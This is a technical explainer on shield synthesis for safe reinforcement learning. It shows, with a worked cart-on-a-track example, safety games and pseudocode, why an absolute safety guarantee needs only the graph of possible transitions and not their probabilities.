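# Shields Built from Abstract Models: Safety Guarantees from Possible Transitions, Without Probabilities

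## What a shield is and what it needs to know

A shield is a program that runs alongside a learning agent and stops it from taking actions that could lead to an unsafe state. The agent may control a drone, a vehicle or a character in a simulator. It learns by trial and error, and some of the actions it might try would do damage. Before an action takes effect, the shield checks it against a model of the agent's surroundings and allows or blocks it. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), in *Communications of the ACM*, is the current overview.

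### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. Over many episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy earns a high expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

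The standard mathematical description of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states with one starting state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function P. For each state s and action a, P gives a probability distribution over next states, so P(s, a)(s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A separate function gives the rewards. The agent does not know P when learning begins.

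In an invented example, a cart runs on a track with cells 0 to 5, and cell 6 is a drop. The cart's speed is 0, 1 or 2. In each step the agent picks an action, the action changes the speed, and then the cart moves forward a number of cells equal to its new speed. Any position past cell 6 counts as cell 6.

| Action | Effect on the speed |
|---|---|
| Brake | falls by 1 or by 2, never below 0 |
| Coast | stays the same |
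| Accelerate | rises by 1 or stays the same, never above 2 |

For instance, "accelerate" takes a cart in cell 2 at speed 1 to cell 4 if the speed rises to 2, and to cell 3 if it does not.

Besides the cart's position and speed, its full description includes the battery level (10 values), the destination (4) and the colour of the parcel on board (3). Six cells and three speeds make 18 combinations, and the other details multiply these by 120, giving 2,160 states on the track. To turn the rules above into an MDP, somebody would have to specify how often "brake" lowers the speed by 1 and how often by 2, and how often "accelerate" has no effect.

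### Why exploration is unsafe

Suppose the agent that drives the cart gets a reward for every delivery and a penalty for going over the edge. It starts with no information about the edge and learns about it by driving over it. A simple learner keeps a separate entry for every state-action pair, so it may have to drive over the edge again when the battery is full or the parcel is a different colour.

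Every reinforcement learner divides its time between exploration (trying actions to see what they do) and exploitation (using the actions that have worked best so far). It learns nothing without exploration, but exploring means acting before the consequences are clear. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a learner can avoid undesirable states altogether only if it has outside knowledge.

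A bigger penalty helps, but the agent still learns from accidents, which the designer wanted to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after training, when the agent no longer explores, it is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions. Other researchers add a separate cost that the agent has to keep low while it pursues its reward. Shielding instead blocks unsafe actions and leaves the reward unchanged.

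The survey illustrates the difference with a simulated drone that has to deliver packages on a grid without hitting buildings or a second drone. In the shield's model, the second drone actively tries to collide with the first. The researchers trained one agent with the shield and one without, with a negative reward for every violation, and averaged the results over five runs of roughly 120,000 time steps. The unshielded agent committed many hundreds of violations but eventually learned to keep clear, and by the end its reward was about as high as the shielded agent's. The shielded agent committed no violations and converged in a fraction of the time.

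The method guarantees that no violations occur, but not that learning is faster. Learning was faster here partly because the hard part of the task was avoiding the second drone, which the shield handled. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, since an agent may generalise better if it has seen some unsafe states.

### Safety properties and unsafe states

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. If an infinite run of the system violates the property, some finite beginning of that run already violates it, and no continuation can undo the violation. Alshiekh and colleagues give two examples: the level of a water tank never falls below 1 litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds.

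"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a different kind of requirement, called a liveness property. No finite record can prove a violation, because the drone might still arrive later. Shields handle these properties badly. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) explains that a shield that interferes only when it must would put off enforcing a liveness property forever, because the system could always satisfy it later.

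An unsafe state is one in which the violation has already happened. For the cart, with the requirement "never reach cell 6", every state with the cart in cell 6 is unsafe. For the valve, we can't tell from its present position whether closing it now would break the rule, because that depends on when it opened. The standard solution is to add a counter to the state that records the seconds since the valve opened. We can then detect a violation from the state alone. The same construction works for safety properties in the usual formal languages, so we can speak only of unsafe states without losing generality.

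A shield has to be able to intervene earlier than the last action before an unsafe state. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. A state is dangerous if nothing bad has happened so far but no choice of actions can rule out reaching an unsafe state. A shield has to keep the agent out of dangerous states as well as unsafe ones, and finding them amounts to solving a game against the environment.

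### Where the idea comes from

Control theorists developed the core of this idea long before the term "shield" was used. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) studied processes that move from one discrete event to the next, and asked when a supervisor can keep such a process within legal behaviour. The supervisor can forbid some events, such as the start of a machine, but cannot prevent others, such as its breakdown. Ramadge and Wonham reduced the question to finding the largest set of legal event sequences that the supervisor can enforce, so that it forbids no more than it has to.

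The term "shield" comes from hardware design. A few properties of a circuit may have to hold with certainty even when the circuit is too complex to verify as a whole or contains parts whose supplier withholds the source code. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer et al., 2015) proposed attaching a small component that monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would violate one of these properties. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.

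A component that always showed red to everyone would satisfy both rules but be useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore require correctness, meaning that the circuit and shield together always satisfy the properties, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes an output only when necessary and then as little as possible. The shield must also act immediately. Some earlier enforcement methods halted the program or delayed its outputs until they were known to be harmless, but neither approach works for a traffic light.

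Alshiekh and colleagues carried the idea over to learning agents in August 2017, with the same pair of demands, and Alshiekh and colleagues published a conference version at AAAI in 2018. (The 2025 survey credits this step to the journal article *Shield synthesis*, also of 2017, although the two parts of that article deal with hardware and with human operators of drones.)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, by Fulton and Platzer, also from 2018, presents a closely related method that was developed independently and is based on theorem proving. The method, Justified Speculative Control, starts from a computer-checked proof about a controller for a physical system with continuous motion. The controller allows several actions at each point, and the proof shows that all of them are safe if the system obeys certain differential equations. At runtime, one monitor restricts the learner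 to those actions, and another checks each observed step against the equations. As long as the observations fit the equations, the proof also applies to the learner's actions. Once they don't fit, the proof no longer applies, and the method lets the learner try any action.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can intervene before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield passes the agent's choice on unchanged if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield as a function from states to sets of actions, and a post-shield as a function from a state and the agent's chosen action to the action to carry out.

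When the cart is on cell 5 at speed 1, "coast" and "accelerate" would both send it over the edge, while "brake" would stop it where it is. A pre-shield lets the agent choose only "brake". With a post-shield, the agent can choose "accelerate", but the shield replaces it with "brake".

Pre-shields and post-shields have little logical difference. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert each into the other. Listing the choices that a post-shield would leave unchanged gives a pre-shield. Adding a rule that picks a safe replacement for each choice a pre-shield forbids gives a post-shield.

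Pre-shielding and post-shielding affect training differently. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, but it requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms, including proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning, have versions that do, but integration is difficult for algorithms that lack one. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm because it only overwrites the output, but it can teach the agent something false. For example, the agent may pick "accelerate" and the shield may brake the cart instead. If the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to "accelerate", the agent's estimate of that action becomes wrong. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

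The designer of a post-shield must also choose which action replaces an unsafe one. A fixed safe action such as braking is enough, but a replacement close to the agent's original choice disturbs its learning less. Some algorithms rank their actions, so the shield can use the agent's second choice.

In either position, the shield should not interfere with an agent that behaves well. A shield that blocks few actions is called permissive, and a maximally permissive shield never interferes with a safe agent. Heck and colleagues note that classical shields, which rule out unsafe states altogether, have this property.

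### A specification and a model

Computing a shield requires a safety specification and a model of the environment. The specification separates permitted from forbidden behaviour and does not depend on the agent's task. For the cart, it is "never reach cell 6", wherever the cart is going. The computation also does not depend on how the agent works inside, so the same shield can serve a learner that stores its estimates in a table and one that uses a neural network.

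The shield uses the model to predict what an action may lead to, and its guarantee covers only what the model describes. A shield can ensure that the system never enters a state labelled "collision", but not that a camera recognises the obstacle in front of it. The designer also has to supply a translation from sensor readings to states of the model.

Models also take a lot of work to write. Pranger and Könighofer observe that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning, although its theory is well developed. They partly blame missing software, since the existing tool for probabilistic environments did not connect to the Python libraries in which most researchers train their agents. Their own library provides that connection. The other obstacle, which the library does not remove, is that someone has to write the model, typically as an MDP in a specialised modelling language that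 many practitioners have never learned.

For the cart, a complete MDP would need a probability for every outcome of three actions in each of 2,160 states. How much of this information a shield needs depends on the guarantee it must provide. An absolute guarantee means that the system never reaches an unsafe state, provided the model is right. A probabilistic guarantee means that, if the model is right, the system reaches an unsafe state with at most a stated probability.

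## Why possible transitions are enough for an absolute guarantee

For an absolute guarantee, the shield's model needs no probabilities. It only has to contain the possible transitions. A possible transition is a step from one state to another, under some action, that has probability above zero, however small. Together, the possible transitions form the transition graph. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a function T that gives, for each state s and action a, the set of states that can come next:

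T(s, a) = {s′ : P(s, a)(s′) > 0}

When the cart is in cell 5 at speed 2, "brake" can lead to two states. Either the speed falls to 0 and the cart stays in cell 5, or the speed falls only to 1 and the cart goes over the edge. The graph shows both outcomes but not how often each occurs.

### The proof

Take any policy. It may choose at random, and its choices may depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the system follows a finite path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ of states and actions. The probability of this path is a product:

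π(a₀) · P(s₀, a₀)(s₁) · π(a₁) · P(s₁, a₁)(s₂) · … · P(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)(sₙ)

Here π(aᵢ) is the probability that the policy picks aᵢ after the path up to that point. A product of finitely many numbers is zero only if one of them is zero. So the path has a probability above zero exactly when every step is a possible transition and the policy has a nonzero probability of picking each action along the way. We say that the policy can produce such a path.

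A run that violates a safety property does so after finitely many steps, so it begins with exactly one finite path that ends in its first unsafe state. There may be infinitely many such paths, but they are countable, and the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is the sum of their probabilities. Because no term is negative, the sum is zero only if every term is zero. A policy therefore reaches an unsafe state with probability zero if and only if no path it can produce in the transition graph reaches one.

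If the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero, no run can reach one, because any run that did would begin with a path of positive probability. Rustenholz (2021) writes in *Qualitative properties of Markov Chains*, a set of slides on a standard textbook, that "States almost never reached are (really) never reached". In many other areas of probability theory, an event with probability zero can still happen.

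The same argument applies to dangerous states, from which every policy can produce a path to an unsafe state. Whether a state is dangerous depends only on the graph, so two MDPs with the same graph have the same dangerous states and the same maximally permissive shield. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014), which deals with agents that don't know which of several MDPs they are in, restates the general result that the states from which some policy stays safe with probability one depend only on which outcomes have positive probability. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use the same independence from exact probabilities for agents that cannot see the whole state.

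The probabilities may change from step to step or depend on earlier events, and the proof still works as long as no new transition becomes possible. For example, if the cart's brakes wear down and more often lower the speed by only 1, its shield remains valid.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield without probabilities blocks only what it has to, given what the model contains. Suppose the shield blocks an action because the model allows a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. They construct an MDP that fits the model and spreads the probability evenly over all the outcomes the model allows. Every finite path that the model allows then has a positive probability, including the paths that end in a violation. If the shield allowed the action, the agent would run a risk that no later choice could remove. The model doesn't rule out that this MDP is the real one, so the shield has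 to block the action.

### Varying the cart's brakes

Let q be the probability that "brake" lowers the speed by only 1 when the cart is at speed 2. In cell 5 at speed 2, "coast" and "accelerate" both send the cart over the edge. "Brake" does so with probability q and otherwise stops the cart, which can then stay still forever. The lowest risk any policy can achieve from this state is therefore q.

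The cart can get into this state by coasting from cell 3 at speed 2. A shield with an absolute guarantee must either allow or block that move.

| q | Lowest risk from cell 5 at speed 2 | "Coast" from cell 3 at speed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | blocked |
| 0.5 | 50% | blocked |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | blocked |
| 0 | none | allowed |

Lowering q from 0.9 to 0.001 makes the manoeuvre 900 times less risky but doesn't change the shield. A further drop to 0 would be hard to notice in any one trip, but it removes a transition from the graph. Cell 5 at speed 2 is then no longer dangerous, so the shield allows three more choices: "coast" and "accelerate" from cell 3 at speed 2, and "accelerate" from cell 3 at speed 1. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies MDPs with unknown quantities like q and gives the general rule that whether the probability of reaching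 a set of states is exactly 0 or exactly 1 stays the same for all values that leave the graph unchanged.

An absolute guarantee has to treat a risk of 0.001 like 0.9 and unlike 0, because even a small risk matters when the cart runs for a long time. If the cart takes a risk of 0.001 on every trip, the probability of at least one accident in 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With no limit on the number of trips, an accident is certain for every q above 0 and impossible for q = 0. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) proves a general version of this for a broad class of games. If two models have the same possible transitions, small differences in their probabilities only slightly change what a player can achieve. If their possible transitions differ, the result can be 0 for one model and 1 for the other, even when the probabilities are almost equal.

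### Why a limit of 5% needs probabilities

The proof works only for a risk of zero. Suppose the designer accepts a risk of at most 5%. From cell 5 at speed 2, the cart meets this requirement if q is 0.04 and fails it if q is 0.06, but the graph is the same in both cases.

Katoen (2011), in *Qualitative Properties*, a lecture on verifying probabilistic systems, distinguishes qualitative properties, which concern whether a probability is above 0 or equal to 1, from quantitative properties, which compare it with some number in between. Fixing a policy that depends only on the current state turns a finite MDP into a finite Markov chain. The standard method for computing the probability of reaching a set of states in such a chain follows the same division. A graph search finds the states where the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. For all other states, one has to solve a system of linear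 equations whose coefficients are the transition probabilities.

Brorholt and colleagues build shields that accept a stated risk, so they have to estimate probabilities during training, even though they assume the graph is known from the start.

### Chance and an adversary

For safety, it makes no difference whether chance or a hostile opponent picks the outcome of each action. An opponent who may pick any possible transition can produce exactly the same paths as chance. If none of these paths reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe against both.

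This no longer holds when the agent must eventually reach a goal. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin until it shows heads. The probability of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so heads comes up eventually with probability one. If an adversary chooses the side instead, they can choose tails forever. Both cases have the same graph of possible transitions, which includes the endless run of tails.

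The difference arises because "eventually heads" is a liveness property, which only an infinite run can violate. The probability of endless tails is the infinite product ½ · ½ · ½ · …, which is zero even though every factor is positive. The step in the proof from "every transition is possible" to "the path has positive probability" therefore works only for finite paths. Junges and colleagues distinguish almost-sure reachability, where runs that miss the goal may exist but have a total probability of zero, from sure reachability, where no such run exists. Also, no finite number of tosses guarantees heads. *Parametric LTL on Markov Chains* (2014) states more generally that if a finite Markov chain can enter a cycle that avoids the goal, no finite number of steps guarantees reaching the goal.

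In a finite model, the exact graph still determines whether a policy of this kind reaches the goal with probability one. Katoen's condition is that, from every state the system can reach, some path leads to the goal. (The system stops once it reaches the goal.) This is enough because, if the model has n states, each reachable state has a path to the goal of at most n steps, and that path has positive probability. Let ε be the smallest of these probabilities, which exists because there are finitely many states. The chance of missing the goal for n steps is then at most 1 − ε, and for k · n steps it is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The transition probabilities affect ε, and so how long the system is likely to take, but the limit is zero for every positive ε.

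For goals, however, the graph has to be exact. Superfluous transitions are harmless for "never" because the model still contains every real path, so if none of its paths reaches an unsafe state, no real path does either. At worst, the shield blocks more than necessary. But a superfluous transition can make a guarantee about reaching a goal false. Suppose the cart stands still in cell 0 and has to reach cell 1. In the model, "accelerate" either raises the speed or leaves it the same, so an agent that keeps accelerating gets the cart moving with probability one. If the motor is broken, the transition that raises the speed never occurs in reality, and the cart stays in cell 0 forever.

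Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* that if the requirement is only to avoid certain states, a shield computed from an over-approximation (a model that contains every real transition and perhaps some that never occur) is also a shield for the real system. If the requirement includes reaching a goal, their theorem needs a model with exactly the real transitions. Even then, the shield can only keep the agent away from dead ends and can't make it move towards the goal. They therefore assume that the agent is fair, meaning that in any state it visits infinitely often, it also tries every allowed action infinitely often. A fair agent then reaches the goal with probability one, but nobody can say in advance how many steps it will need.

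### Infinite and continuous models

With infinitely many states, even the exact graph no longer determines whether the system reaches a goal with probability one. In Katoen's example, a random walker starts in cell 1 of an endless row of cells and at each step moves up one cell with probability p or down one with probability 1 − p. Let x be the probability that the walker ever reaches cell 0.

Take p = 0.6. With probability 0.4, the first step goes down and the walker has arrived. With probability 0.6, it goes up to cell 2, and the walker then has to come down by one cell twice. Each descent succeeds with probability x, so both succeed with probability x². This gives

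x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The equation has two solutions, 2/3 and 1, and the right one is 2/3. The probability of arriving within n steps is 0 for n = 0. If it is at most 2/3 for some n, then for n + 1 it is at most 0.4 + 0.6 · (2/3)², which is again 2/3. It therefore never exceeds 2/3, however long the walk lasts, and one walker in three drifts upwards and never comes back.

With p = 0.5, the equation is x = 0.5 + 0.5x², and its only solution is 1, so the walker is certain to reach cell 0. Both walks have the same graph because the walker can step up or down from every cell above 0. The argument for finite models doesn't apply here because it relies on a smallest probability ε above zero. From cell n, the walker needs at least n steps to reach cell 0, so the probability of going straight down approaches zero as n grows.

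The result for "never" still holds here. If cell 0 is unsafe, the walker is at risk for every p below 1, because a single step down is possible. The proof only requires that we can list all the finite paths, and we can do that even with infinitely many states, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The proof fails in a continuous space, where a state may be any real number. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a hot-water tank whose outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. If all values in this range are equally likely, each exact value, such as 0.5, has probability zero, so no transition would be possible by the definition used so far. A model of the tank has to give a set of reachable states instead. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, so a tank that holds 50 litres will hold between 50 and 52 a second later. The guarantee then covers every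 sequence of levels that these sets allow, and the model still contains no probabilities.

### What designers know

The water tank also shows a practical benefit of doing without probabilities. Its designer knows the limits of the flows, which might come from the width of the pipes and the strength of the pump, and doesn't need to know how often people draw hot water. The tank must stay below 100 litres, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in per second and nothing flows out, which adds 6 litres. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93.

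Similarly, the construction of the cart's brakes determines that its speed falls by either 1 or 2. How often each happens depends on the weather, the load and the state of the brake pads, and may be different next month. Könighofer and colleagues give a shortage of data as one reason for leaving probabilities out. A single observation proves that a transition is possible, but measuring a probability of about 0.001 to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 380,000 observations.

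Brorholt and colleagues call knowledge of the graph "much more realistic" than knowledge of the exact probabilities. That is plausible for pipes and brakes, where physics or a design document sets the limits. It is less clear when nobody can list the outcomes in advance, because an outcome that hasn't occurred in the data may still be possible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method with a graph given in advance and with one learned from data. Learning the graph requires a minimum number of samples for every action in every state, and somebody has to supply a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

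## Computing a shield as a game against the environment

A shield with an absolute guarantee must keep the agent safe under every possible outcome of its actions. The standard way to compute one is to solve a safety game, in which the environment is an opponent that chooses the outcomes. In each round, the agent picks an action a in the current state s, and the environment then picks the next state from T(s, a). The agent loses as soon as the game reaches an unsafe state and wins if that never happens.

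Könighofer and colleagues turn an MDP into a game by removing the probabilities and letting the environment choose among the possible outcomes. In their example, a drone flies over a grid, and wind may push it northeast. If the drone flies north from cell 3A, the environment can move it north to 3B or northeast to 4B. In the game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment moves first by picking an observation, and the agent responds with an action. Moves alternate in both games, so the two versions differ only in where a round begins.

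### Working backwards from the unsafe states

The algorithm collects all states from which the environment can force a violation. It starts with the set of unsafe states, D₀ = U, and repeats one step:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, T(s, a) contains a state in Dᵢ}

The condition requires at least one bad outcome for every action because the agent can choose the best action and the environment can then choose the worst outcome. After i rounds, Dᵢ contains exactly the states from which the environment can force a violation within i steps. The algorithm stops when a round adds no new states, which happens after at most as many rounds as there are states.

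The final set D consists of the unsafe and dangerous states. All other states form the winning region W, where the agent can stay safe forever. In a state s of W, the shield allows an action a exactly when every possible outcome lies in W, that is, when T(s, a) ⊆ W.

The first round finds the states in which every action can send the cart over the edge. At speed 0 or 1, braking leaves the cart where it is. At speed 2, braking moves it forward by at most one cell, so braking can send it over the edge only from cell 5. "Coast" and "accelerate" certainly send it over the edge from there, so the first round adds cell 5 at speed 2.

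In the second round, a state would qualify if every action could lead either over the edge or to cell 5 at speed 2. But braking never leaves the cart at speed 2, and from the 17 remaining states it never sends the cart over the edge. The round adds nothing, and the algorithm stops. These are the actions that the resulting shield allows:

| Cell | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | all three | all three | all three |
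| 3 | all three | brake, coast | brake |
| 4 | all three | brake, coast | brake |
| 5 | brake, coast | brake | none (dangerous) |

The cart has 18 states on the track and three actions, and the shield allows 42 of the 54 state-action pairs. Three of the other 12 belong to the dangerous state, and six could send the cart over the edge immediately. The last three, which don't cause an immediate crash, are "accelerate" from cell 3 at speed 1, and "coast" and "accelerate" from cell 3 at speed 2.

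For example, if the cart accelerates from cell 3 at speed 1, it moves to cell 4 at speed 1 or to cell 5 at speed 2. Both cells are on the track, but in the second case the brakes may fail to stop the cart in time. A program that checked only the next step would allow the action and might then have no safe action left.

More rounds are needed when danger builds up over several steps. Suppose the cart has a fourth speed, 3, and the same brakes. The first round then adds cell 5 at speed 2 and cells 4 and 5 at speed 3. From cell 3 at speed 3, braking keeps the cart on the track but may take it to cell 5 at speed 2, while the other two actions send it over the edge. The second round therefore adds cell 3 at speed 3, and the third adds nothing. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, forcing a collision takes the environment one, two or three steps, depending on the cell.

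### Running time

Carried out literally, the algorithm would search the whole graph again in every round. A better version keeps a count, for each state, of the actions that still look safe:

```
D := U
queue := all states in U
for each state s outside U:
    count[s] := number of actions available in s

while queue is not empty:
    remove a state t from queue
    for each pair (s, a) with t in T(s, a):
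        if s is not in D and (s, a) is not blocked:
            block (s, a)
            count[s] := count[s] - 1
            if count[s] = 0:
                add s to D and to queue

W := all states outside D
for each state s in W:
    shield(s) := all actions a for which (s, a) is not blocked
```

Every state enters the queue at most once, so the program follows each transition backwards at most once. The running time is therefore linear in the size of the graph, as Könighofer and colleagues state. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), gives the bound as the number of states times the number of actions, which is equivalent if each action has only a few outcomes. The program only counts and compares, so it has no rounding errors.

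### Why the shield is correct

Three properties follow from the construction, assuming that the system starts in W, the model contains every real transition, and every state has at least one available action.

*The shield is safe.* Every allowed action leads from W to a state in W, whichever outcome occurs. The system therefore never leaves W, which contains no unsafe state.

*The shield allows at least one action in every state of W.* Suppose it blocked every action in some state s of W. Then every action would have an outcome in D, and the algorithm would have added s to D before stopping. This contradicts s being in W.

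*The shield is maximally permissive.* Suppose an agent is safe without a shield, meaning that none of the paths it can produce in the model reaches an unsafe state, but that it could at some point choose an action the shield blocks. That action has an outcome t in D, and t belongs to some Dᵢ. Whatever the agent does from t, the environment can move to a state in Dᵢ₋₁, then to one in Dᵢ₋₂, and so on until it reaches U. So the agent can produce a path to an unsafe state, which contradicts the assumption. The shield therefore never interferes with a safe agent, even one that acts randomly or remembers the past.

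If the starting state lies outside W, no shield can give an absolute guarantee on this model. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirements in such cases, if possible.

The third property needs a careful definition of "interfere". Suppose the cart coasts from cell 3 to cell 5 at speed 2, then brakes and happens to stop. This run contains no violation, but the shield would have blocked the coasting. Cano Córdoba points out that the definition of minimal interference in the 2017 journal article *Shield synthesis* would require a shield to leave such a run alone. He therefore defines interference in terms of agents instead of single runs, under which a shield should never correct an agent whose possible runs are all safe. The coasting agent doesn't qualify, because its brakes might not have stopped it. With this definition, he proves that the game yields the only pre-shield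 that is correct and interferes as little as possible. The best post-shield is also unique, except that the designer can choose which safe action replaces a blocked one.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent can switch between safe policies at any time, as long as each step stays in W. This fails for liveness properties. In Cano Córdoba's example, an agent has two actions, a and b, and must choose a at least once. A correct shield has to stop an agent that would choose b forever, so at some step it must replace b with a. But another agent might choose b up to and including that step and a afterwards. This agent would meet the requirement without help, so every correct shield, however late it intervenes, corrects some agent that is already correct.

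### Properties with memory

For a safety property that depends on the past, the state has to include a memory, like the counter that times the open valve. Consider the rule that a valve, once shut, stays shut for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, a common language for such requirements, Alshiekh and colleagues write it as

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The formula requires that whenever the valve is open and then shut one second later, it stays shut for the two seconds after that.

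A program can translate such a formula into a safety automaton, a small machine that reads the valve's setting every second and remembers just enough to detect a violation. This one needs four states and a fifth for "violation", which it never leaves:

| Current state of the automaton | If the valve is shut next | If the valve is open next |
|---|---|---|
| open | shut for 1 second | open |
| shut for 1 second | shut for 2 seconds | violation |
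| shut for 2 seconds | shut for 3 seconds or more | violation |
| shut for 3 seconds or more | shut for 3 seconds or more | open |

The next step is to combine the automaton and the model into one game, called the product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a model state s and an automaton state q. An action a can lead from (s, q) to (s′, q′) for any s′ in T(s, a), where q′ is the automaton's next state. A pair is unsafe if q is "violation". The algorithm then runs on the pairs as before.

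Combining the two matters because a rule about the valve can conflict with a rule about the water level. Shutting the valve is harmless by itself, but the shield has to forbid it if the tank could run dry before the valve may open again. In the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose rules also include a minimum opening time and limits on the water level, the product has 602 states.

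The number of states in the product is at most the number in the model times the number in the automaton. If there are several rules, each has its own automaton, and the sizes of the automata multiply. Bloem and colleagues expected this to remain manageable because the critical properties of a complex system tend to be few and easy to specify.

A shield for a property with memory must track the automaton's state while the system runs. Alshiekh and colleagues also pass that state to the learner. Otherwise the learner couldn't distinguish situations that look the same but could call for different actions. With this extra input, the environment, automaton and shield together form another MDP. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges with the shield, provided the shield's rule for correcting actions doesn't change over time.

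They tested a rule of this kind on a robot that had to visit coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid in a fixed order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took 2 seconds. For a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent but no bombs, it took 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots incurred penalties for violations.

### A second drone as the opponent

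The environment's moves in a safety game can also represent another agent's decisions, such as those of the hostile second drone in the delivery task of Könighofer and colleagues. A shield that wins against the hostile drone also protects the learner from one that follows a fixed route or moves at random, as long as that drone makes only moves that the model contains.

The shield was a pre-shield, and the learner was a version of proximal policy optimisation that accepts a list of forbidden actions, with its default settings. The agent received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violations, and a small penalty for each step. The shielded agent had no violations. The survey plots the unshielded agent's running total of violations, averaged over five runs, on an axis that extends to 1,500, but gives no exact figure.

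The proof rules out violations when the simulator follows the model, so observing none mainly confirms that the software works. The shielded agent's faster learning is more informative because the proof doesn't cover learning speed, but it was observed on only one task.

Modelling the other drone as an adversary also has a drawback. If that drone could trap the learner's drone from the starting position, that position would lie outside the winning region and no shield would exist. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly.

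### Tools and model sizes

They computed the drone's shield with Tempest, which Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) presented in *TEMPEST* as the first tool for synthesising shields. Tempest extends Storm, a program for analysing probabilistic models, with algorithms for games. It accepts models in which some outcomes depend on chance and others on an opponent. For worst-case guarantees, Pranger and Könighofer recommend replacing the random outcomes with an adversary's choices. If no chance remains, each action's risk is either 0 or 1, so every threshold below 1 gives the same shield.

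Many other programs solve games, but most compute only one winning strategy, while a shield needs every safe action in every state. Pranger and Könighofer note that PRISM and PRISM-games, two widely used tools, can compute strategies but have no built-in way to export lists of all safe actions. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) names Uppaal Tiga as a tool that computes shields for timed games, and introduces a tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

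The finished shield is usually a lookup table. For each state, Tempest lists the allowed actions and the probability of staying safe after each. Such tables are quick to use but hard to read. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain them with small decision trees. These first sort the states into four groups: safe states, where the shield allows every action; critical states, where it allows only some; dangerous states; and unsafe states. On the track, the cart has 11 safe states, six critical ones and one dangerous one. If a user asks why the shield blocks an action, the method produces a tree of what could happen next, even if the agent takes the safest available action from then on. For "accelerate" from cell 3 at speed 1, the tree would show the cart reaching cell 5 at speed 2 and then going over the edge despite braking.

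Reported model sizes vary widely. Pranger and colleagues computed probabilistic shields, covering only the next 14 steps, for a robot that shares a warehouse with other robots. The game had 5,184 states with six shelves and 186,624 with 60. Könighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Their figure is for the environment, and they recommend computing the shield on a smaller model that leaves out whatever doesn't affect safety.

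A running time linear in the size of the graph helps only if the graph is small enough to build. Each variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take, so ten variables with ten values each give ten billion states.

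## Leaving out state variables that do not affect safety

The cart has 2,160 states on the track, but its shield covers only 18 combinations of cell and speed because it leaves out the battery level, the destination and the colour of the parcel. Könighofer and colleagues name the temperature and the drone's goal position as other features that a shield may not need, though the agent still needs the goal. Leaving out such variables may let a designer compute a shield for a system whose full model is far too large for computing the best policy.

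For the guarantee to hold in reality, the smaller model has to stand in the right relation to the real system.

### From real states to abstract ones

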